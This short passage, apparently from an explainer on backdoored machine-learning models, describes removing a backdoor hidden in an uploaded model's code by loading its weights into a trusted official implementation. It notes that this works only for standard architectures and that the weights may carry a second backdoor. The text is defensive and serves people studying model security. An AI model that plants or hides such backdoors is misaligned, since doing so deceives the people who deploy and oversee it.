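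The simplest repair is to discard the uploader's code and load the weights into a trusted official implementation, which doesn't contain the hidden rule. This requires neither images nor the trigger, but it works only if the model has a standard architecture. It also removes only the backdoor in the code, and the weights may contain another.
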